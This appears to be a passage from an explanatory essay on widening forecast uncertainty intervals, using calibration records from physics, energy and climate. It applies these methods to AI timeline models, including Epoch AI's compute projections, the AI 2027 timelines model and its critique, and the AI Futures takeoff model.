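A factor of 2 is easy to pick and hard to defend. A better way is to collect old intervals made by the same method and count how many contained the true value, which gives their coverage. A normal 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the centre, and a 50% interval extends 0.674. If nominal 90% intervals caught the truth only half the time, then 1.645 stated standard deviations were really worth 0.674, and the stated figure was too small by a factor of 1.645/0.674, or about 2.4. In general

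k = z(nominal coverage) / z(actual coverage)

where z is the number of standard deviations to each side that encloses a given share of a normal distribution.

| Actual coverage of 90% intervals | Widening factor | New 90% range (OOM a year) | Halving times (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3 | 0.098 to 0.182 | 3.1 to 1.7 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 0.088 to 0.192 | 3.4 to 1.6 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 0.076 to 0.204 | 4.0 to 1.5 |
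| 50% | 2.4 | 0.060 to 0.220 | 5.0 to 1.4 |

Estimating the widening factor from past intervals takes a lot of them. If 10 out of 20 contained the true value, the long-run coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, and the factor from 1.5 to 4.7. Intervals from the same few years are also likely to miss together, so 20 of them may be only as informative as five or six independent ones. AI forecasters have few resolved intervals for growth rates, so they mostly have to borrow a factor from fields with longer records.

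### Error bars in physics

Physicists have published error bars for more than a century, and later measurements have made it possible to check them. Youden, in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, recalled that when two laboratories measured the same constant, the gap between their results was almost always a large multiple of the error either had estimated. The usual cause is an error that affects all of a laboratory's observations alike and so doesn't show up in their scatter. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, give the example of Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which was off by three standard deviations because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

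Henrion and Fischhoff also counted such surprises. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% had a 98% interval that missed the later value, when only 2% should have. In seven smaller sets, the share of misses ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. If errors are normally distributed, bringing the misses down to 2% requires widening the intervals by a factor of 1.3 when 7% miss, 1.6 when 14% miss and 4.1 when 57% miss.

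Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, did this on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey compared measurements of the same quantity in pairs and divided each difference by the pair's combined standard error. If the stated errors were right, 95% of these ratios would be below 1.96. Instead, 95% were below 3.5 in medical research, 4.0 in nuclear physics, and 7.2 for a set of seven fundamental constants. Important quantities were no better measured than others, and high stated precision could be a bad sign. Among nuclear lifetimes, disagreements relative to the stated errors were almost twice as large when those errors were below 0.5% as when they were larger.

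The Particle Data Group, which compiles the standard tables of particle properties, widens its averages by a rule. For N measurements xᵢ with standard errors sᵢ and a precision-weighted average x̄, it calculates a scale factor

S = √(χ²/(N − 1)), where χ² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²/sᵢ²

If S is above 1, the group multiplies the error of the average by S. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) includes a passage in which the group notes that this factor sometimes becomes large when new data conflict with old.

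The same rule would widen the normal-normal posterior when the two estimates conflict. In the earlier example, with a trend at 0.25 and an expert at 0.10, S is 4.2 and the posterior widens from 0.204 ± 0.017 to 0.204 ± 0.069. Its 95% range then includes both estimates. For the milder disagreement between 0.14 and 0.10, S is 1.1 and the posterior barely widens.

But the scale factor accounts only for visible disagreement. Henrion and Fischhoff describe six pre-1973 measurements of a particle physics parameter that agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations. Chip price trends could have the same problem, because both of Epoch AI's series rely on peak speeds from specification sheets.

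### Energy, population and climate projections

Forecasts have a worse record than measurements. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) checked projections of American energy production and use in 1990. The projections were made in 1983, 1985 and 1987, and covered about 180 sectors each year. Each projection had a low, a reference and a high estimate, and Shlyakhter assumed that the forecasters meant the range to contain the true value 68% of the time. The 1987 projections were somewhat more accurate, but their ranges were also narrower, so misses that were large relative to the range were about as common as in 1983.

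In about a quarter of the cases, the error was more than 100 times the implied standard deviation. Shlyakhter excluded these cases, arguing that uncertainty about the model's parameters could not explain them. The factor below is therefore too low for anyone who also wants protection against such errors.

To turn such records into a margin, Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, treats the widening factor itself as uncertain. The true standard deviation is t times the stated one, and t has the density

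f(t) ∝ exp(−(t − 1)²/2u²) for t > 1

The parameter u measures how badly a field tends to understate its errors. Averaging over t gives a distribution with longer tails than a normal one. For u of at least 1, the chance of a miss larger than x stated standard deviations, for x above about 3, is roughly

exp(−x/(0.7u + 0.6))

Shlyakhter found that a u of about 1 fits physical measurements, and a u of about 3 fits both the energy projections and a set of United Nations population projections. Setting the expression to 10% gives the half-width of a 90% interval, which is 3.0 stated standard deviations for u = 1 and 6.2 for u = 3. The half-width under a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations, so the widening factors are 1.8 and 3.8.

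The climate precedent rests on a judgment about models rather than a count of past misses. In its 2013 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) called the 5th to 95th percentile range of its models' projections of late-century warming only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%, because the models might not cover all the uncertainty. If the distribution is normal, treating a 90% range as a 66% range means the true 90% range is wider by a factor of 1.645/0.954, or about 1.7.

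| Record | Evidence | Widening factor |
|---|---|---|
| Particle properties, Henrion and Fischhoff | 98% intervals missed 7% of the time | 1.3 |
| Smaller physics sets, Henrion and Fischhoff | 98% intervals missed 14% of the time (median) | 1.6 |
| Climate models, IPCC | 90% model range treated as 66% | 1.7 |
| Medical research, Bailey | 95% of differences within 3.5 standard errors | 1.8 |
| Nuclear physics, Bailey | 95% of differences within 4.0 standard errors | 2.0 |
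| Fundamental constants, Bailey | 95% of differences within 7.2 standard errors | 3.7 |
| Energy and population, Shlyakhter | 90% of errors within about 6.2 standard deviations | 3.8 |

The factor for physical measurements gives the running example a 90% range of 0.080 to 0.200 OOM a year. The factor for energy projections widens the range to 0.016 to 0.264, or halving times from 19 years down to 1.1, and a forecaster would then learn very little from eleven years of careful price data. The larger factor probably overcorrects a fitted rate, because the energy ranges came from running a model under different assumptions, not from a regression, and were never statistical intervals. A forecaster who has already used Farmer and Lafond's formula to add future shocks has also accounted for part of the uncertainty that the factor of 3.8 is meant to cover.

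Shlyakhter advises choosing the record that most resembles the quantity being estimated, applying the widening factor last, and stating the factor so that readers can undo it. Otherwise, an expert could widen a range, an analyst could widen it again, and nobody could tell how much of the final spread came from data.

Experts' own ranges also need a widening factor, but a less stable one. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed over 60,000 judgments by national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly, so a factor measured before such training would be too large after it. A correspondent in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) doubts that any mathematical correction will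 work consistently and puts more hope in psychological methods. Asking the chip expert better questions would probably help more than multiplying the range afterwards.

### Choices behind a single factor

Widening an interval by a factor of two can produce quite different distributions, because a rate and its halving time are not proportional. The forecaster therefore has to choose which quantity to widen. The next table doubles the margin of the same trend on three scales.

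| Scale | 90% range (OOM a year) | Halving times (years) | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not widened | 0.107 to 0.173 | 2.8 to 1.7 | 12× to 54× |
| Rate | 0.074 to 0.206 | 4.1 to 1.5 | 5.5× to 114× |
| Logarithm of the rate | 0.088 to 0.224 | 3.4 to 1.3 | 7.5× to 174× |
| Halving time | 0.095 to 0.264 | 3.2 to 1.1 | 9× to 440× |

The largest plausible ten-year gain is nearly four times as large when the interval is widened on the halving time as when it is widened on the rate. The rate is the natural choice for a fitted trend because the regression's error is roughly symmetric on that scale. The logarithm of the rate suits a forecaster who is sure that prices will keep falling, because it rules out negative rates.

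A symmetric factor also treats misses in both directions as equally likely. This was about right for the energy projections, whose errors fell evenly on both sides, but it is wrong when a method misses mostly in one direction. Suppose past estimates of a rate were 1.5 standard errors too low on average, with a spread of one standard error around that average. The root-mean-square error is then √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.8 standard errors, so a symmetric factor based on it would widen the interval 1.8 times, when raising the estimate by 1.5 standard errors would correct the problem without any widening. Cotra's algorithmic input had this kind of one-sided error.

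The right widening factor also depends on the shape of the tails. If errors were normal but larger than stated, one factor would correct the intervals at every confidence level, but Bailey's data on fundamental constants require a different factor for each level.

| Gap between two measurements (combined standard errors) | Share of pairs with a larger gap | Share expected if normal | Factor needed |
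|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 32% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 22% | 4.6% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.27% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.00006% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.9% | practically zero | 4.6 |

A widening factor chosen to correct the 68% interval leaves the 95% interval far too narrow, and a factor chosen to correct the extremes makes the middle too wide. Shlyakhter tested a normal distribution with an adjustable widening factor against the physics data and rejected it as a very poor fit. Bailey got the best fit from Student t distributions with two or three degrees of freedom. People's own ranges also need a larger factor at the extremes. In typical studies, 55% to 75% of true values fall outside 50% ranges, which implies a factor between 1.1 and 2.1. For 98% ranges, 20% to 45% fall outside, which implies a factor between 1.8 and 3.1.

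The shape of the distribution for a growth rate determines how likely extreme values are. A normal distribution with a 90% range of 0.074 to 0.206 gives a 1 in 4,300 chance that price-performance will decline over the long run. A t distribution with two degrees of freedom and the same 90% range gives a 1 in 80 chance. The same change can have large effects on policy. In Shlyakhter's sea-level example, the estimated chance of a rise of more than 150 cm by 2050 increases 3,400-fold, to 1.8%, when long-tailed errors (u = 1) replace normal ones.

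Long tails also give some probability to absurd values, and Shlyakhter notes that the limits for cutting them off have to come from outside the model. Triangular distributions, which METR used for every parameter of its 2026 timeline model, have the opposite fault because they give no probability to values beyond their end points. Widening one moves the end points outward, but values just past them still get no probability.

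Widening one input can widen the forecast by much less. In the earlier example, the training requirement had a standard deviation of 5 OOM and the growth rate had one of 0.1 OOM a year. Doubling the growth rate's standard deviation widens the total spread by only 6% after ten years and 34% after thirty. Someone who wants a final distribution twice as wide would have to widen the requirement as well, or stretch the output directly. Stretching the output is simpler, but it hides which assumption is in doubt and leaves no principled way to use new data on chip prices to narrow the forecast.

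Correlation between inputs can do as much as a widening factor. Suppose the growth rates of spending, chip price-performance and algorithmic efficiency have standard deviations of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.10 OOM a year (invented figures). If they are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of

√(0.10² + 0.04² + 0.10²) = 0.147

With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of inputs, the margin on the total is 0.199, which is 1.35 times as large as it would be if the inputs were independent. Positive correlation is plausible, because an AI boom would increase spending on larger training runs, chip development and research, and a crash would cut all three. A simulation that draws the inputs separately leaves out this correlation. Multiplying every margin by 1.35 would correct the total but would overstate the uncertainty in each input.

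### Adjusting spread in AI forecasts

*Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* explains that Hobbhahn widened the output of the adapted model "post-hoc", adding uncertainty in a personal forecast to make up for the fixed growth rates in Biological Anchors. Hobbhahn wanted a wider spread partly because the arguments for very short and for much longer timelines both seemed convincing, and there was no good way to settle the conflict. Wars, pandemics, economic crises and unknown unknowns were further reasons.

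The gap between the 10th and 75th percentiles widened by a factor of 1.1, from 27 years in the best-guess model (2025 to 2052) to 30 in the personal forecast (2028 to 2058). The median also moved five years later, because most of the added considerations could only cause delay. The published percentiles aren't enough to separate the effect of this shift from the widening.

Epoch AI made a change that resembles a widening factor but has the opposite effect. Its 2023 timeline model takes the training requirement from the Direct Approach, which starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a language model's prediction error falls with more parameters and data. The method then estimates how good the predictions must be before a human judge would need to read a great deal of text to tell the model's work from an expert's. Two of the inputs came from staff polls. One is the length of text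 over which the model's work must pass for an expert's, with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (word fragments). The other is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge, with a median of 53.

Epoch AI regards the answer as a soft upper bound, since developers may find a cheaper route to the same ability than imitating human text. It therefore rescaled the distribution by 5/7 around 10^25 FLOP, which was roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. If T is the original requirement, the new one is

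log10(T′) = 25 + (5/7)·(log10(T) − 25)

A requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30, and one of 10^39 becomes 10^35. Current trends give a combined growth of 1.19 OOM a year, so the first change brings the date forward by 1.7 years and the second by 3.4 years.

The rescaling shifts the centre but also shrinks the spread, so a standard deviation of 5 OOM would become 3.6. This is an odd way to express an upper bound, because not knowing how far the true requirement lies below the bound adds uncertainty. A forecaster could instead subtract an uncertain gap, say 2 ± 1 OOM, which would lower the centre by a similar amount and raise the standard deviation slightly, from 5 to 5.1. The formula also moves any requirement below 10^25 upward, for example from 10^18 to 10^20, although Epoch AI wanted more weight on low values. The 5/7 factor is a judgment about where the answer should lie and is not based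 on any record of past coverage.

### Wide inputs and very early dates

Widening an interval to express more uncertainty can produce bold forecasts. Suppose the training requirement has a median 6 OOM above today's effective compute and a standard deviation of 3 OOM. The model then gives a 2% chance that today's compute is already enough. Doubling the standard deviation raises this chance to 16%, even without new evidence that early success is more likely.

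Updating on the fact that transformative AI has not arrived solves part of this problem. Epoch AI did this in a separate step, which treated arrival as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs approach the required size. It then updated on the years that developers had spent at each scale without success, including eight at around 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. The simplest version of this update rules out every compute requirement that developers have already met. This removes the absurd 16% from the example, but the chance of crossing the threshold within the next year is still twice as high with the wide distribution (6%) as with the narrow one (3%).

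That remaining difference comes from knowing less about the requirement. A forecaster who finds 6% too high needs a reason to think low requirements are unlikely, and should then reduce the probability on that side of the distribution only. Keeping both sides narrow to avoid early dates would also understate the chance of late ones.

Widening the interval on a growth rate moves the late dates more than the early ones. If the gap is fixed at 6 OOM and growth is 1.19 OOM a year with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 90% range for closing the gap is 4.2 to 6.4 years. Doubling the standard deviation changes the range to 3.6 to 8.6 years, so the early end moves by seven months and the late end by more than two years. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give a related reason why late forecasts are less certain. In their model, computing and the research workforce grow more slowly further into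 the future, so the same uncertainty about what AI requires covers more calendar years.

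## Probabilities for continuation, slowdown and acceleration

Widening an interval still describes one trend with an uncertain rate. A forecaster may instead be unsure which of several things will happen, such as whether chip prices will keep falling at the fitted rate or a slowdown will set in. Each possibility then becomes a scenario with its own distribution of rates p_k and its own probability w_k. The input distribution is the mixture

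p(b) = Σ w_k·p_k(b)

Suppose the forecaster in the running example sees a 60% chance that price-performance keeps growing at 0.14 OOM a year and a 40% chance that it slows to 0.05. A tenfold gain then takes either 7.1 or 20 years. Averaging the rates gives 0.104 OOM a year and a wait of 9.6 years, while averaging the waits gives 12.3 years. Neither average matches the wait in either scenario.

A simulation can pick a scenario for each rollout and then draw a rate from that scenario's distribution. If the rate has a standard deviation of 0.02 within each of the two scenarios, the mixture has a standard deviation of 0.048. The mixture gives a 6% chance that the tenfold gain takes between 9 and 12 years. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives 22%, because its density is highest between the two scenarios' rates.

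The median of a mixture can change sharply with the weights on its scenarios. If one forecaster puts 60% on continuation and another puts 45%, their median waits are 8.3 and 13 years. Readers therefore need the weights as well as the median.

The weights also change quickly with new data. If a single year's change has a standard deviation of 0.063 OOM, as in the earlier example, one year of growth of 0.05 OOM raises the probability of the slow scenario from 40% to 65%, and three such years raise it to 93%.

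### Epoch AI's reversion dates

Training compute had doubled about every 20 months before deep learning and about every 6 months since 2010. In *Projecting compute trends* (2022), Epoch AI asked how long the fast trend could last before growth reverted to the older pace. It simulated 10,000 paths, and for each one it refitted both growth rates to random resamplings of the historical data and drew a reversion date from a mixture of three distributions.

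The three distributions came from an earlier argument that spending on training can't outgrow the economy for long, but that cheaper computing delays the point at which developers run out of budget. The last column below adds up growth year by year, using doubling times of 6 and 20 months and Epoch AI's rule for the slowdown.

| Scenario | Weight | Years for the cost of computing to fall tenfold | Fast trend lasts until about | Growth in compute, 2022 to 2040 |
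|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 0.75 | 12 | 2030 | 6.7 OOM |
| Middle of the road | 0.20 | 7 | 2034 | 8.0 OOM |
| Bullish | 0.05 | 4 | 2040 | 9.2 OOM |

The weights were best guesses, and Epoch AI invited readers to substitute their own. Later hardware data favour the middle scenario over the one given three-quarters of the weight, which assumed that a tenfold fall in the price of computation would take 12 years. Epoch AI's 2023 rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year implies 7.1 years, and its rate for recent chip purchases implies 5.8 years.

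Within each path, growth slows gradually. The growth rate at time t is a weighted geometric mean of the fast rate g_DL and the slow rate g_M, whose margin Epoch AI had narrowed by judgment:

g*(t) = g_DL^w(t) × g_M^(1 − w(t))

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²))

where R is the reversion date. According to Epoch AI, the weight w equals one half at that date. But setting t = R gives exp(−1/2), or about 0.61. The weight reaches one half only after 1.18 times the stated interval, so a path meant to revert in 2030 gets there in mid-2031. At the reversion date, compute doubles every 9.6 months under the printed formula and every 11 months with a weight of one half. That is a small error next to the ten-year spread between the scenarios.

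The formula for the whole path has a larger problem. It reads

C(t) = C(2022) × e^(g*·t)

If g* is the blended rate at time t, the printed formula applies the slower rate at t to every year since 2022, including the years of faster growth. The correct exponent is the sum of each year's growth. For a path that reverts in 2030, the sum gives 4.1 OOM of growth by then, while the printed formula gives 3.0, which is 12 times less compute. Under the printed formula, growth also almost stops around 2033, at 0.03 OOM a year, and then recovers.

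Epoch AI's published results don't seem to contain this error. Their median projection rises by 2.8 OOM between 2025 and 2030. That is closer to the result of adding up yearly growth, which gives 2.3 for a 2030 reversion and 2.7 for a 2034 one, than to the printed formula's 1.3 and 2.0. The code probably differs from the formula in other ways too, because the median still grows by 0.25 OOM a year in the 2070s, while a 20-month doubling time would give 0.18.

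Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in 2025 would use 10^25.90 FLOP, with a range from 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. The largest run was roughly 10^25 FLOP when Epoch AI built its 2023 timeline model. Two to three years of growth at 5× a year would bring that to between 10^26.4 and 10^27.1 FLOP by the end of 2025. These last two figures are extrapolated, not measured, but even the lower one is above the projected range.

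Epoch AI's range extended 0.57 orders of magnitude below the median but only 0.24 above it, because all three scenarios had the fast trend continuing and then slowing, and none allowed growth to speed up. Epoch AI described the work as a projection of past trends and not a prediction, but a forecaster who used the range would also have left out the possibility of acceleration.

### Three curves in AI 2027

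AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the model behind its dates. The model forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Unlike the previous scenarios, the model's scenarios included acceleration.

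The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizons, using the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. It starts from 15 minutes in March 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland put the required horizon at ten years of work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. Both then assigned probabilities to three shapes of growth:

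- exponential, in which every doubling takes equally long (45% for Lifland, 50% for Jurkovic);
- superexponential, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (45% and 40%);
- subexponential, in which each doubling takes 10% more time (10% and 10%).

If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

A negative α gives the subexponential case. Starting from 15 minutes, it takes 16.3 doublings to reach Lifland's requirement and 10 to reach Jurkovic's. The table applies the formula to their median inputs and omits the model's other adjustments.

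| Shape | Lifland, years from March 2025 | Jurkovic, years from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Exponential | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| Subexponential | 14.0 | 6.0 |

In Lifland's forecast, the date changes by up to 11 years depending on the shape of the trend. Averaging Lifland's three values of α would make each doubling 3.5% shorter than the last and give a wait of 4.7 years, which again matches none of the scenarios.

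The evidence for these weights was thin. One argument was that METR had seen an early sign of a speed-up, though this rested on few data points. The other, a conceptual argument, was that for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, since anyone who can manage a month of work already has most of the skills for two. Lifland and Jurkovic said it was unclear whether this would carry over to AI. Their 10% makes the later step take 63% as long as the earlier one, a figure that can't be derived from either argument.

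### The critique and the reply

The longest criticism of the model came from a pseudonymous computational physicist, who mainly objected to the superexponential curve. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. That period is the first doubling time divided by the 10% reduction (T₀/α). With median inputs it is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028. The starting horizon and the horizon a superhuman coder needs don't affect that date.

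The superexponential forecast is strangely insensitive to the measured starting ability. Lowering the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, adds almost 36 doublings. These would take over 13 years on the exponential curve, but they add only eight months on the superexponential curve.

The critique also objected that the model fixed α at 10% in every run, although α was one of the model's most influential parameters. It showed that curves with very different forecasts fit the historical points about equally well. One example curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while another gave a horizon of a few months. The Bayesian comparison of METR's trajectories described earlier had the same problem.

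Even the "exponential" scenario bent upwards, because the model separately sped up progress as AI began to do AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a note that their probabilities described the trend before this speed-up was applied. They also found a bug in the speed-up calculation. With a speed-up of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The error moved the model's median by about nine months.

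Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of AI 2027's authors, accepted several corrections but defended the use of acceleration. They thought the case for it was stronger at long horizons, where going from 100 years to 1,000 should be easier than going from one day to ten. They also held that judgment was unavoidable because there was no data on many important factors. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that people have to act on some view of timelines, for example when deciding whether to go to law school if AI might transform the job market before the degree pays off.

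That is a good argument for publishing an uncertain model, but it doesn't support a 45% weight over a 20% one. The critique was right that the data gave little basis for choosing between them.

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025. In the revised version, acceleration began immediately in only 25% of runs, with a growing chance of starting later as horizons lengthened, and α was treated as uncertain. The median for the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The new treatment of when acceleration starts added about five months, and the uncertainty in α added one. A better account of diminishing returns to software research added 13 months, more than the changes to the acceleration assumptions, which had drawn the most criticism.

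### One parameter for the shape

In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the three shapes with a continuous parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon gets. If the first doubling requires D orders of magnitude of effective compute and each later one requires d times as much as the one before, then n doublings require

D × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

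Growth is superexponential if d is below 1, exponential at exactly 1 and subexponential above 1. A distribution over d covers every degree of acceleration and slowdown, whereas the old model allowed only three cases. But the distribution still reflects opinions about the shape of growth, and any value of d below 1 still leads to an infinite horizon at a finite amount of compute.

The larger change is that the new model uses effective compute in place of calendar time. In the 2025 model, a doubling took a certain number of months. Now it takes a certain increase in effective compute, and the speed of that increase depends on computing, researchers and automation. A slowdown in chip supply therefore slows the horizon's growth without any change to d, and a speed-up from AI research makes it grow faster. This lets the model distinguish acceleration caused by faster growth in effective compute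 from acceleration caused by d, although the two look the same on METR's chart.

The shape of the trend still strongly affects the forecast. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, switching from the superexponential median to a pure exponential moves the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Combining the exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months brings the date back to 2030. A forecaster who rejects acceleration but accepts the recent pace therefore gets a date close to that of one who accepts acceleration from a slower start.

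With Lifland's median inputs, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old model with superexponential growth. The write-up of the new model attributes about two of the five years to a weaker effect from partial automation, and about one year each to revised parameters, slower growth in computing and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments. The horizon curve accelerates in both models, so its shape is not among the listed causes.

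*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also offers a rule for how long a trend will continue, which is about as long as it has already lasted. One common way to make this exact is to set the chance that a trend of age a survives another t years at

a / (a + t)

Under this rule, METR's trend, which was about seven years old at the end of 2025, would have a 70% chance of lasting another three years and a 50% chance of lasting another seven. Applied to training compute in 2022, when the fast trend was 12 years old, the rule gives a median reversion date of 2034. That date matches Epoch AI's middle scenario, which Epoch had given a probability of only 20%. The rule doesn't account for chips or budgets, so it is better for checking scenario weights than for setting them.

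Kokotajlo considered whether the faster growth since 2024 was the start of the predicted acceleration. He leaned against it because progress had also sped up on benchmarks that nobody expected to be superexponential, and reinforcement learning offered a simpler explanation. By contrast, the AI safety group Redwood Research judges in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that horizons at 50% reliability are already well into superexponential growth for software tasks whose results a computer can check. An AI can write tests for such a task, notice its own mistakes and keep trying, so one bad decision rarely ruins a long project. Both views could be right, because AI can't correct itself in this way where nobody can easily check the work.

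### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other measures alongside time horizons. They did so because the curve's shape was disputed and because nobody knew what time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1:

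u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/T)

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2×, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20×. The uplift above 1× must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19/1) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model's requirement of 32× lengthens the wait to 25 months. The uplift method is much less sensitive to the chosen requirement than the time-horizon method, in which raising the required horizon from one month to 100 years adds ten doublings, or 41 months at four months each.

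The forecast is more sensitive to the starting uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04× to 1.2×, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave 4×. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the Automated Coder arrives in the spring of 2030 if the starting uplift is 1.04× and in the autumn of 2027 if it is 4×.

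The survey also implies a doubling time of about two months, since reported uplift rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months. AI Futures Project raised this to 3.5 months because the newest model was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo raised it again to five months, partly out of deference to two other researchers. Adjustments therefore account for about three of the final five months.

The revenue method fits the leading company's revenue as an exponential function of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index was rising by 15 points a year. But the forecasters expected growth to slow, and used a current rate of 5× to 7× a year.

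Each forecaster then weighted the three methods, giving uplift the most weight, and combined the resulting dates in a mixture. The model therefore used scenario weights again, but for ways of measuring progress instead of shapes of growth. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident.

Some of that confidence was premature, because the three methods share the same projections of computing, staff and automation, and the same people chose the inputs to all of them. AI Futures Project acknowledged that these people might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Kokotajlo also drew on a comparison with AI 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. This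 comparison relies less on the model, but it still assumes that events will follow the scenario's order.

### A surprise outside the weights

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's November 2026 estimate that AI was providing a 1.7-fold speed-up, far more than their model had projected. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. At that time, Kokotajlo saw a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters expected one in 2027.

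Part of the change came from keeping only the runs that matched the estimate. This is the right calculation if the model's structure is correct and it simply drew unlikely inputs. But an observation that a model considered so improbable is also evidence that the model lacks a scenario. Suppose a forecaster had held back 5% in August for the possibility that the model badly underestimated automation, and that a 1.7-fold speed-up had a 50% chance in that case (both numbers are invented). After the observation, the probability of the reserved scenario rises to

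0.05 × 0.50 / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 40%

Filtering existing runs can't produce this result, because none of those runs include the missing scenario. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also made simpler extrapolations outside the model. One based on self-reported productivity gave mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, and the others gave dates in 2027. Most of those used the same evidence of recent acceleration, so they only weakly support each other.

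Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes what the acceleration means. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation, but more computing power for experiments could still be a likely cause. The cause matters for the forecast because acceleration from automation is self-reinforcing, while extra experiments sustain it only as long as companies keep adding chips at the faster rate. Tadepalli adds that evidence about AI research doesn't cover fields where AI systems may lack data, so it can't settle how soon a superhuman researcher would lead to AI that beats experts at everything.

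### Time horizons if compute slows

A slowdown in computing is the scenario with the clearest mechanism behind it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what it would do to time horizons. They treat the horizon Y as some function of effective training compute, A × C, where A is the algorithmic multiplier and C is physical compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

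dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger β means that ideas get harder to find faster, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. After a while, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows for each 1% of extra effective compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that γ was roughly constant too. If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of horizons.

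Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had used the compute. The horizon levelled off slightly among the largest models. Two families are not much evidence, and Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the result as decisive.

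They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Higher milestones suffer more because more of the remaining distance falls in the slow period. If growth drops to a fraction f of its old rate at time s, a milestone due at time m is late by

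(m − s) × (1/f − 1)

With growth halved from 2028, a milestone due in 2030 slips by two years and one due in 2032 by four.

Progress since then has made the 50% example out of date. METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, which would have to double 2.6 times to reach one month of work. At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would get there in September 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, it would get there by mid-2028.

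The faster pace is also a problem for the theory, because horizon growth roughly doubled after 2023 without a matching speedup in training compute. Faster growth in experiments would fit the equation, as Tadepalli's explanation suggests, but automation would not, because the model assumes that compute alone limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues state that this assumption rules out AI improving itself through software alone, which drives the fastest runs of the AI Futures Model. A forecaster who combines the two models is therefore assigning probabilities to competing accounts of what limits research.

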